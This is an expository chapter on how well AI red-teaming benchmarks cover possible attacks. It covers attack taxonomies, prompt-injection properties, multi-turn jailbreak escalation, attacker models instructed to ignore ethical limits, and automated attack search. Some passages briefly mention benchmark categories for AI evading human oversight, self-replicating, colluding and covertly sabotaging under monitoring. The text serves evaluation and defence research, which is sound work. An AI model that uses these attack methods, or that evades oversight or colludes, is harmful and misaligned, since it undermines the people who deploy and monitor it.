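A test can't reveal a kind of failure that none of its cases would trigger. Auditors look for such gaps by reading the cases, without running a model. They set a list of categories, sort the cases into them, and count the empty ones. For the legal chatbot, they might draw a grid of ten areas of law by three kinds of user (the public, lawyers and attackers). If all 520 questions come from the public and concern tenancy or employment, they fill two of the 30 cells, or 7 per cent.

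That figure depends on the list as much as on the questions. If an auditor merges the ten areas into two, civil and criminal law, there are only six cells. The same questions fill one of them, so coverage rises to 17 per cent.

An audit also can't find hazards that are missing from its own list. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a list of risks for people who audit AI systems, offers a partial remedy, which is to compare the list with someone else's. NIST, the US standards agency, sets out twelve risk areas for generative AI. The Eticas list covers seven of them directly and four in part, and has no category for intellectual property. This comparison can't reveal risks that both lists omit.

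### A grid of attacks

Leaving a class of attack out of a benchmark can make a model's worst-case score look better but never worse, so it matters how many classes the common benchmarks omit. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) tried to count them. They had a language model extract attacks from 932 security papers published since 2023, merged 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks, and sorted these into 507 types. Merging was a large part of the work, since one well-known attack method went by 29 names. The 507 types include 77 methods for generating attacks and another 106 types that appear in none of the papers, which the team added from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker might do.

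They then placed every attack type in a grid, with the attacker's four aims as rows and the six defences an attack can get around as columns. The defences are the rule that some instructions outrank others, training against manipulation, input filters, safety measures that work only on text, the separation of instructions from outside data, and the protection of the model's internal workings. The table gives the number of attack types in each cell. Letters mark the cells that three benchmarks test: H for HarmBench, I for InjecAgent and A for AgentDojo. The last two test AI agents against prompt injection.

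| Attacker's aim | Instruction ranking | Training against manipulation | Input filters | Text-only safety | Separation of outside data | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Control of the model's tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disruption of service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

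Together, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo fill at most 6 of 24 cells, or 25 per cent. HarmBench has only a few methods in two of its four cells, and a stricter auditor would exclude those two and count four filled cells across the three benchmarks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo fill the same two cells, neither of which HarmBench fills, so Iyer and colleagues are wrong to report that no two of the benchmarks overlap. Three more public sets, including AdvBench, add no new cells.

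The six cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types, so counting types instead of cells raises the figure from 25 per cent to about 80 per cent. The lower figure gives a cell with one known attack as much weight as a cell with 125. When types are counted, most of the weight goes to the attacks that researchers have written most about. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, because disruption of service has few entries partly for lack of study. That is a fair objection to the higher figure, but counting cells equally doesn't measure danger either, since the number of cells depends on how someone chose to divide up the attacks.

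Neither figure is the share of attack types that the benchmarks test. A filled cell shows only that someone tested something in it. HarmBench, for example, has 18 attack methods, while its four cells contain 364 attack types.

The grid is also less exact than it looks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the theft of private information through outside data, a cell for which the taxonomy lists no attacks. When a second language model sorted 200 of the attacks again, it chose the same row for 94.5 per cent of them but the same cell for only 80.5 per cent.

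No benchmark covers the disruption of service row or the model internals column. This is the most robust finding, because merging or splitting the other categories would not change it. One published attack on service made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as much hidden reasoning while their answers stayed correct. A judge that reads only the answers would score all of those replies as harmless, and the operator would learn of the problem from a higher computing bill. Prompt-based tests can't cover model internals because testers would need access to the inside of the model. Iyer and colleagues looked only at public benchmarks, so companies may test both areas privately.

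### Combinations of properties

A two-dimensional grid can't record everything that matters about an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection using nine properties, each with two possible values. One of the two values generally takes more effort from the attacker or requires extra abilities in the target system, such as long-term memory.

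| Property | Simpler value | Other value |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instruction | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Number of parts | One | Several |
| Visibility to the user | Visible | Hidden |
| Readability | Plain | Needs decoding or translation |
| Trigger | None | Acts only under a condition |
| Agent's stored memory | Unchanged | Changed for later tasks |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it |
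| Effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the content |
| User's task | Disrupted | Completed as asked |

Nine properties with two values each give $2^9 = 512$ full combinations, which is a lot to test on every system. Testers of ordinary software have a cheaper measure, pairwise coverage. It is the share of all possible pairs of values that occur together in at least one test case. There are 36 ways to choose two properties out of nine, and each choice allows four pairs of values:

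$$\binom{9}{2}\times 2^2 = 36 \times 4 = 144$$

A test set can contain hidden attacks and attacks on an agent's memory but no hidden attacks on memory, so it covers both values but misses the pair. Chang and colleagues found that nine benchmarks combined missed 19 of the 144 pairs (13 per cent), including 15 of the 36 pairs (42 per cent) made up only of values from the right-hand column. Most of the benchmarks consist largely of visible, plainly worded, one-part attacks with no condition attached, and the rarer values come mainly from small sets built to study them.

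By the same arithmetic, adding test cases does not always increase coverage. A single case has one value for each property, so it covers 36 pairs. A thousand rewordings of it still cover 36, unless a rewording changes one of the nine properties. One new case with the opposite value for every property would cover another 36, so the two cases together would cover half of all pairs. Similar cases help a team estimate the harm rate more precisely for that kind of attack, but not for other kinds.

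The largest of the nine benchmarks has 208,095 attacks from a public contest, all built around four scenarios. Chang and colleagues labelled the scenarios rather than the individual attacks, so they may have missed some variety in what the contestants wrote.

They also tested whether filling a gap exposes new failures. They took 40 user tasks from AgentDojo and paired each with a randomly chosen attack. An agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna withstood all 40. They then had another model rewrite the cases so that each attack depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of the agent's work. Seven of the 40 new attacks succeeded. Zero successes in 40 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise to 17.5 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the method, though, because the team picked this model partly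 for its perfect record on the original cases. The rewriting could also change the user's task.

Adding a defence didn't always help. The most effective of the four tested let through only one of the 40 attacks, but with it the agent completed just 27.5 per cent of the users' tasks. Another let through eight, one more than with no defence. On the original cases, all of these set-ups had looked equally secure because no attacks succeeded.

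### Test prompts and real queries

Kaur compared test prompts with what people type to chatbots, rather than with a list drawn up by researchers. The test prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the real queries were 9,089 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity by the words that two texts share and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 for shared words and 0.19 for meaning. The averages between benchmark prompts and real queries were 0.057 and 0.055. By both measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries.

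Some of this is expected, because harmful requests share a subject while ordinary queries can be about anything. Kaur also concludes that the two benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks. The evidence for redundancy is weaker, because on other measures the benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries.

The comparison's main limit, as Kaur states clearly, is that it uses ordinary queries rather than attack traffic. A benchmark's attacks could be far from everyday use and still close to what real attackers send, as its makers intend. Checking this properly would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to read a benchmark's attack success rate as the rate at which ordinary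 users encounter harm, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks miss the attacks that matter.

Real conversations can also supply weights for the categories. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. It refused 97.8 per cent of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm accounted for 0.05 per cent of queries and sexual content for 5.9 per cent. Multiplying gives about one unrefused query in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a much lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.)

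Weights like these are suited to measuring how often users encounter harmful output, but they would give almost no weight to a request for help with a chemical weapon, because hardly anyone sends one. An auditor concerned about catastrophes also has to consider severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between levels of harm.

### Where the test cases come from

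People decided what to put in these sets and what to call harmful. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. They also compared four widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Year | Size | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 38,000 comparisons written by people | Whatever human raters judged harmful |
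| AdvBench | 2023 | 500 attack strings | Breaking the model's safety constraints |
| BeaverTails | 2023 | 30,207 questions with answers | Successful jailbreaks and unsafe replies |
| HarmBench | 2024 | About 2,400 test cases | A standard taxonomy that includes violence, hate and self-harm |

The sizes of the test sets are hard to compare because people count different things. Iyer and colleagues, for example, count 510 harmful behaviours in HarmBench, presumably because one behaviour can yield several test cases. The sets differ more seriously in how they define harm. A reply that upsets a rater without breaking any rule could be harmful under HH-RLHF's definition but harmless under AdvBench's.

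Ten of the 22 people in a study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reused existing datasets, and they usually adopted the definition of harm along with the prompts. One drew harmful instructions from AdvBench to build a new attack set, and another took questions from BeaverTails together with its 14 categories. Some had good reasons, since reusing a familiar set makes results comparable with earlier work. But the researchers found that people rarely questioned a definition once it was in place. One person did remove 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright.

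Reusing a test set also carries over any repetition in it. The person who worked with BeaverTails said it listed more than 100 harmful actions, but most were rewordings of one another. Another person made a similar complaint about AdvBench. Even automated filtering depends on earlier choices. One person kept only the prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged and that drew replies Meta's safety classifier judged harmful, so the filtering would have removed any harm that neither tool recognises.

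People who built test sets from scratch had to choose what to include. One team building a dataset about social stigmas collected candidates from papers and by asking people, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another developer prioritized illegal advice over fake news about celebrities, which he considered less severe. These decisions are defensible, but a later user who sees only the finished prompts can't tell that anyone made them.

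This supports the criticism that red teaming depends on hand-picked cases, and extends it to automated testing, where software often starts from an existing set. However, the interviews are limited as evidence about industry, because 15 of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in companies. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with an expert from another field. This is a particular weakness for hazards such as toxic gases. One interviewee said that only a professional could judge whether an answer about them was accurate.

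### Audits by hazard

Auditors can use an official list of hazards instead of drawing up their own. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that this list barely mentions fundamental rights. A test set could therefore cover all four risks but include very little on discrimination.

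In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into 22 finer categories from the code, which describe what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Five categories were empty: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with other AI systems. Only 17 questions tested CBRN capabilities, and only 31 tested offensive cyber skills.

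They also grouped the categories under the four systemic risks, which put 88.2 per cent of the questions under harmful manipulation, 1.7 per cent under CBRN risks, 0.8 per cent under cyber offence and 0.4 per cent under loss of control. The manipulation figure is so high because it includes questions about bias and hallucination, and because the sorting model often classified ordinary exam questions as tests for hallucination, on the grounds that a wrong answer would be a false statement. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent, directly concern persuasion or deception.

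The CBRN figure is inflated too. More than half of the questions it counts are included because they supposedly test a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Nearly all of those come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, and it is hard to see how an exam question tests that tendency. The 17 questions directly about CBRN capabilities make up less than 0.01 per cent of the total.

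However, these are mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, not red-teaming sets. Prandi and colleagues chose five of them from the benchmarks that major developers mention in public reports, and added Humanity's Last Exam to see whether a newer set would fit the code better. Their survey of those reports shows that OpenAI and Anthropic also used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but these are not among the six. The empty categories are therefore a good reason not to rely on popular benchmarks to show compliance with the code, but weak evidence that nobody tests for these hazards.

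A later audit found tests for several of them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorted 40 benchmarks for AI agents by ten kinds of risk. Six deal mainly with autonomy and control, including one on self-replication and one on covert sabotage under human or automated monitoring. Nine deal with groups of agents, and several of those test for collusion. Of the ten kinds of risk, only robustness has no benchmark mainly devoted to it.

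Li and colleagues warn that such counts overstate how thorough the testing is. All nine benchmarks for groups of agents run in a closed test environment with a restricted set of tools, and none tests how one agent's mistake might cascade through the others. They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed, with a score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Four benchmarks is a small sample, but the result suggests that a good score for one kind of risk can't replace a missing test of another.

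In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) mapped 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks to the code's four risks, helped by the MIT Risk Repository, a public catalogue of AI risks. Each risk has some items, but the team had looked for benchmarks with clear evidence on each one, so this shows that material exists but not how well it covers the field. They acknowledge that coverage is uneven.

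They tested 18 models on several versions of each item, changing its wording or framing and also placing it in a simulated workplace. When they counted only the worst result for each item instead of the average, the models' safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Some fall is inevitable, because a minimum can't be higher than an average. In a blind check, 17 per cent of the altered items also no longer tested the original harm. Even so, a test set that has each item in only one wording can cover every category and still make models look safer than they are.

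All these lists, like most benchmarks, contain only hazards somebody has already thought of. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 test for risks defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of risk, and just two are designed in a way that could reveal an unexpected kind. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out.

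## Experiments on instructions and testers: how the set-up changes what is found

Testers usually learn from their instructions which hazards to look for. A team told to find "anything harmful" in the legal chatbot may spend its time differently from a team told to find false deadlines in eviction cases. Because the teams also differ in other ways, reading their finished prompts won't show how much of the difference comes from the instructions. An experiment can isolate the effect of the instructions by changing only them.

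Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some of them had worked on the 2024 comparison of six public exercises. They began with 228 exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated, and identified thirteen ways instructions vary. Four concern the text itself: how narrow its subject is, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The others are the testers' expertise, role, pay, time limits and permitted actions, the system they attack, how they report results, how success is judged, and whether they work at the same time.

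Red-teaming exercises vary so widely in their instructions and pay that two looking for the same harm in the same system may have almost nothing else in common. Instructions range from a single line to more than 500 words. One exercise paid $38 for a brief session, while another paid cybersecurity professionals $2,000 for ten hours. Human testers are often told what not to do, such as deleting data. Instructions for attacking models, however, often tell them to ignore ethical limits, because their own safety training might otherwise make them refuse to attack.

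### Forty-five sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers. One was the text that Anthropic gave its crowdworkers in 2022. The others came from Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broad version named only that category, the intermediate version named loss of life, and the specific version added a request about making a particular poison.

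A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set. It then refined them with PAIR, a standard method in which an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt to get past the target. This produced 22,500 attacks on five open models, of which 20,812 gave valid results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

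| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Physical | 14.6 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Psychological | 20.7 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| All three | 18.3 | 16.1 | 17.3 |

Broad instructions did best overall, followed by specific and then intermediate ones, and all the differences are statistically significant. But this order doesn't hold for any one of the three harms. For autonomy and physical harm, successes fell with each increase in detail. Specific instructions did better than intermediate ones overall only because of the results for psychological harm.

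Each step towards more detail also changed the subject. The intermediate version of autonomy harm was about copyright, and the specific version was a request for a long passage from a novel. Psychological harm became self-harm. The experiment used only one such sequence for each harm, so it can't separate the effect of specificity from the effect of these particular subjects.

The subject clearly mattered for GLM-5.2, the largest target. Attacks on it succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5 per cent when they named loss of life or the poison. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm set off refusals that vaguer requests avoided. The higher success rate doesn't make the broad instructions a better test, because it counts all successes equally, and directions for making a poison are more dangerous than most of what "physical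 harm" includes.

Instruction length had the strongest statistical effect. Short instructions had a success rate of 18.0 per cent, medium ones 14.9 and long ones 19.2. For physical harm, however, the rate rose with length, from 10.9 to 13.3 to 15.7 per cent. Instructions with examples succeeded more often than those without (21.7 per cent against 14.4), and instructions that defined harm succeeded less often than those that didn't (15.1 against 18.7).

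The evidence on examples and definitions is weak. Feffer and colleagues noted which of the five original texts had them, rather than adding or removing them, so "with examples" means the Anthropic and UK texts, and "with definitions" means the Meta and UK texts. Anything else distinctive about those texts could explain the results. When a much stronger model wrote the attacks, neither effect was statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for other differences between the five texts, but both were significant without that allowance. The researchers count this as a replication, arguing that the two parts of the analysis overlapped, but it seems more likely that five texts are too few to tell.

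The attacks are also not fully independent, because a hundred of them come from each set of instructions. The statistical model has no term for which set an attack came from, so the results probably look more certain than they are. Counting reworded prompts as new ones causes the same problem.

### How much instructions matter

Feffer and colleagues compare the effects of the instructions and the target model. A typical change of target, meaning one standard deviation, multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied them by 1.24. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 21 and 20 per cent respectively. They conclude that what an exercise focuses on matters nearly as much as which model it tests.

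That holds only because the five targets were about equally easy to attack. When the researchers added an unnamed frontier model as a sixth target, the variation between targets grew so much that the figure of 1.31 rose to about 5.7. On the frontier model alone, instruction length had no detectable effect, although the other three effects remained. In the main experiment, the statistical model included target, harm and instructions but explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The rest presumably came from the wording of individual attacks.

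The paper makes the broader claim that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, so coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". Part of this needs no experiment to show, since testers told to look only for false deadlines will seldom report invented court cases.

The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they exposed. An attacker can succeed often while exposing few kinds of harm, as the DeepMind attacker did when it settled on the word "invisible". A direct test of coverage would give broad instructions to some testers of the legal chatbot and narrow ones to others, sort every failure by area of law, and compare how many areas each group found failures in. Gemini also scored replies partly on how fully they answered the attack, so it could have overlooked a harm that the attacker hadn't asked for.

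Feffer and colleagues do give a few examples where the instructions changed the content of the attacks. Short instructions led to a direct request, while long ones led to a request framed by a story about security research. But the direct request was meant to reveal copyright violations. It asked for an original game concept in the style of an existing game without copying it, and it is hard to see what a model would do wrong by agreeing.

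It is also unclear whether the results apply to human testers. All five texts were written for people, but a language model followed them, and language models can react to changes in formatting that carry no meaning. The researchers suggest that a formal definition of harm may make the model refuse. A lawyer testing the chatbot wouldn't refuse to continue just because her instructions defined false advice. She might stick too closely to the definition, or use it to recognise failures she would otherwise have missed. Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations can't replace research with people, and they hope to encourage such research.

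### One message or a conversation

Designers of an exercise also have to decide how long a tester can keep trying. Many benchmarks send one message and score one reply, which is called single-turn testing. Someone who wants the legal chatbot to forge a court order would probably not give up after one refusal. She might say the order is for a play, or ask for it one part at a time. Multi-turn testing lets testers make these follow-up attempts.

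Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from five companies. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in the outcome. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the testers sent 30,090 single messages and another 6,986 messages in 1,456 conversations, about five per conversation. The middle columns of the table give the success rates for five of the models, in per cent. The last column gives the calculated chance that at least one of five independent single messages would succeed, given the single-turn rate.

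| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Five independent single messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1 | 88.3 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.3 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 16.2 | 17 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 | over 99 |

Nova Micro had the highest single-turn rate of all 15 models, yet it resisted attacks in conversations far better than Gemini 3 Pro. Two other Amazon models also did better in conversations. A buyer comparing these models on single-turn scores could easily pick the wrong one. For eight of the 15 models, the single-turn and conversation rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

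Cisco concludes that single-turn benchmarks understate the risk from attackers who persist. Some of the difference may simply be because a conversation gives the attacker more attempts. The calculation in the last column suggests that five unrelated messages would work about as well as a conversation against Grok and Claude. It probably exaggerates the effect of repetition, because a model that refuses one request is likely to refuse similar ones. The messages in the two tests may also have differed in other ways. But testers would have to give the single-turn attacker the same number of attempts to show that conversation itself weakens a model's safeguards.

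The calculation fails completely for Nova Micro, so repetition alone can't explain the results. An early refusal may make this model more likely to keep refusing, or the conversations may have opened with gentler requests.

Cisco also used few conversations. If it divided them evenly, each model had about 97, which gives GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate a margin of error of nearly nine points either way. Chance could explain GPT-5.4's apparent disadvantage against Claude Opus 4.6, but not the rise for Gemini 3 Pro.

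The study's cleanest comparison is between model settings rather than conversation lengths. When Cisco ran the same multi-turn test on Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode switched on, the attack success rate fell from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the mode is off by default, and that none of the public benchmarks or model cards Cisco reviewed include this kind of difference.

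Anthropic made a similar case against single-prompt tests in a post of 13 November 2026. In a passage quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, it argued that people get harmful information through gradual escalation, so a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately ...". Business Standard describes one of the post's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an effort to find a widowed relative a financially secure partner. Each question looks innocent, and only the whole conversation reveals the plan. As these two outlets report it, the post relies on examples and experience and gives no measured gap between single-turn and multi-turn results, so it explains why a gap might exist but gives little indication of its size.

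Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and reply to whatever the target says. The target fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This rule makes sense when a user might act on a single bad answer, but the failure rate rises with the length of the conversation. If each reply had an independent 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the legal chatbot would fail about 5 per cent of five-turn conversations and 18 per cent of twenty-turn ones.

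### Experts, lay people and software

Who does the testing presumably matters too, but there is much less experimental evidence on this. The 38 human exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed used everyone from members of the public to licensed professionals. They also differed in target, pay, time and instructions, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of expertise. A proper experiment could give housing lawyers and tenants the same chatbot, instructions and two-hour time limit. It would need to record which failures each group found as well as how many, since tenants might ask realistic questions that lawyers wouldn't think of, and lawyers might notice false answers that tenants would accept. Without such experiments, the case for mixed teams has to rest on interviews and common sense.

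Testers' skill varies widely even within one exercise. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, points out that open competitions attract beginners as well as experts, and that some entrants submit the same attack repeatedly, possibly with a script. An average over all attempts can therefore understate what the best testers can do. Suppose ten people each make ten attempts on the chatbot, and one succeeds eight times while the rest never do. The attack success rate is 8 per cent, but the chatbot is clearly not safe from a skilled attacker.

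*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the success rates of manual and automated attempts at the same set of security challenges. Automated attempts had a higher success rate on most challenges, especially those that required systematic exploration or pattern recognition. Manual attempts sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning or a new approach. If users chose whether to automate, the more skilled ones may have been more likely to do so, which would exaggerate the advantage of automation.

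The number of attempts is also a poor basis for comparison. Software often makes orders of magnitude more attempts than human testers, and *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that it may still be more efficient in time or in successful attacks found. A fair comparison could give both sides the same budget, covering wages and computing costs, and report the distinct failures each found. It would still leave out longer-term effects. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that careless automation can limit human testers' chances to develop their skills, and argues for tools that support their judgement instead of replacing it.

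### What a second team would need

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A second team needs to know those settings to check a result.

For the target model, the set-up includes the exact version, its configuration, including any reasoning mode or compression, and how the testers accessed it. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises against testing through an API when the claim is about a consumer chatbot. Feffer and colleagues tested a heavily compressed version of GLM-5.2 and don't know how far its behaviour differs from the full model's.

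The second team also needs the instructions. Where publishing them would help attackers, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing them along the thirteen dimensions. That description would show that two exercises differ, but it would hardly be enough to repeat one, so a trusted second team should get the full text. If the attackers are software, the team also needs to know the attacking model, its settings and the limit on attempts. If they are people, it needs to know their expertise, pay and hours, and anything organisers explained to them in person. In both cases it needs the maximum number of turns, the judge's instructions and the score that counts as harmful.

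In the experiment with 45 sets of instructions, 1,688 attacks were discarded because they gave no valid result. About 17 per cent of the rest succeeded. The overall success rate would have been about 16 per cent if all the discarded attacks had failed, and about 23 per cent if they had all succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wider than the two-point gap in success rates between broad and intermediate instructions.

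Feffer and colleagues set a fairly good example here. They fixed their random seeds, described the judge's prompt and scoring threshold, and offered the raw attacks to safety researchers on request. But they have not yet named the frontier model, so other teams can't repeat that part of the work.

Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn evaluations and 1,000 for simple single-turn ones, with several attempts at each. By the rule of three, 100 independent conversations with no failure are still compatible with a harm rate of up to about 3 per cent.

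With all these details, another team could rerun a software attack and get much the same transcripts. Human testers will never type the same questions twice, so the useful comparison is between the lists of failures. Suppose one team of lawyers finds 10 distinct faults in the chatbot, a second team working separately finds 12, and 3 are on both lists. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from this kind of overlap:

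$$N \approx \frac{10 \times 12}{3} = 40$$

The teams found 19 different faults between them, so about 21 would remain. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Giving both teams the same instructions undermines the first assumption by steering them towards the same faults. Their findings then overlap more, which lowers the estimate of remaining faults even if neither team has looked at immigration law. Repeating an exercise with identical instructions therefore checks whether its findings are reliable, but checking for missing hazards requires at least one team with different instructions.

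## Experiments on automated search: finding varied failures, not only more of them

Human testers tend to look where their instructions point them. An automated attacker looks wherever its objective rewards it, and most objectives reward only success. The attacker learns a way of writing prompts, $\pi$, that maximises

$$E_{x\sim\pi}[s(x)]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $s(x)$ is 1 if the judge scores the reply as harmful and 0 if not. An attacker with one prompt that always works gets the maximum score of 1. An attacker with a hundred different prompts that always work also gets 1, so it gains nothing from the other ninety-nine.

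Trying varied attacks also lowers the attacker's success rate while it is learning. If a known trick works 80 per cent of the time and an untried idea has a 5 per cent chance, each attempt at the new idea yields 0.75 fewer successes on average. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, so the attacker uses the known trick more and more until it hardly tries anything else.

The DeepMind attacker of 2022 relied repeatedly on the word "invisible", and newer attackers still repeat themselves. Damianakis and Psounis found that more than 99 per cent of the successful attacks by Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning in 2026, shared one technique. They also cite OpenAI's GPT-Red, which converged on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. Developers often train their next model on the attacks they find, so a narrow search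 can leave that model defended against only a narrow range of attacks.

### A higher success rate or more kinds of failure

Suppose two searches each make 200 attempts to cause failures in the legal chatbot, and the team's list has ten areas of law. Search A focuses on areas where it has already found failures, while search B makes 20 attempts in each area. The table shows failures found out of attempts made.

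| Area of law | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy | 75 of 150 | 12 of 20 |
| Employment | 15 of 50 | 8 of 20 |
| Immigration | no attempts | 6 of 20 |
| Consumer law | no attempts | 3 of 20 |
| Debt | no attempts | 3 of 20 |
| Family law | no attempts | 2 of 20 |
| Tax | no attempts | 2 of 20 |
| Three other areas | no attempts | 0 of 60 |
| Total | 90 of 200 | 36 of 200 |

A has a success rate of 45 per cent and B only 18, but A found failures in two areas and B in seven. A better indicates how easily someone can break the chatbot, while B gives the developer a more useful list of problems to fix. The three areas where B found no failures remain uncertain, because 20 harmless replies are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 14 per cent. A's results provide no information about the eight areas it never tried.

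B tested all ten areas, so its coverage is 100 per cent. Research papers on automated search often use "coverage" to mean the share of categories in which an attack succeeded, which for B is 70 per cent. A low figure on this second measure can mean that the search was poor or that the model is safe.

The same conflict appears in practice, in results that Damianakis and Psounis cite from ASPIRE, a tool for attacking AI agents. A search that only built on earlier successes had a success rate of 45.5 per cent and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had a success rate of 40.0 per cent and found 81.

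### Rewarding novelty and filling a grid

The simplest remedy is to add a bonus for being different:

$$r(x) = s(x) + \lambda\, d(x, M)$$

Here $M$ is the set of earlier attacks, $d$ is the distance from the new attack to the nearest of them, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to novelty. With the numbers above and a distance of 0.9 for the untried idea, the new idea earns the attacker a higher expected reward only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.83. Most of the attacker's reward then comes from new prompts that don't work. A designer can avoid this by giving the bonus only for successful attacks, but this weakens the incentive to explore.

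The distance between two prompts is also hard to measure. Programs usually compare the prompts' words or their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Damianakis and Psounis cite evidence that attackers inflate these distance scores by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words. An attacker can therefore earn the bonus by rewording its usual attack.

Quality-diversity search replaces distance with a grid. The team chooses the categories, and the program keeps the best attack it has found in each cell. Its objective is to raise

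$$Q = \sum_{c\in C}\max_{x\in A_c} q(x)$$

where $C$ is the set of cells, $A_c$ holds the attacks found so far in cell $c$, and $q$ is the judge's score for how harmful the reply was. An empty cell counts as zero. At each step the program takes a stored attack, has a language model rewrite it for a chosen cell, runs it on the target, and stores it if it beats the attack already there. A second success in a full cell adds nothing unless it is better than the first.

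In 2024 Rainbow Teaming applied this idea to language models, with risk category on one axis and style of attack on the other. For the legal chatbot, a team could use the auditors' 30-cell grid of areas of law and kinds of user. The search might then use an attack that works for tenants as the starting point for one on employment law. The share of filled cells is easy to report and hard to inflate by rewording attacks, but it depends on a grid that people drew by hand.

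### Starting from a written policy

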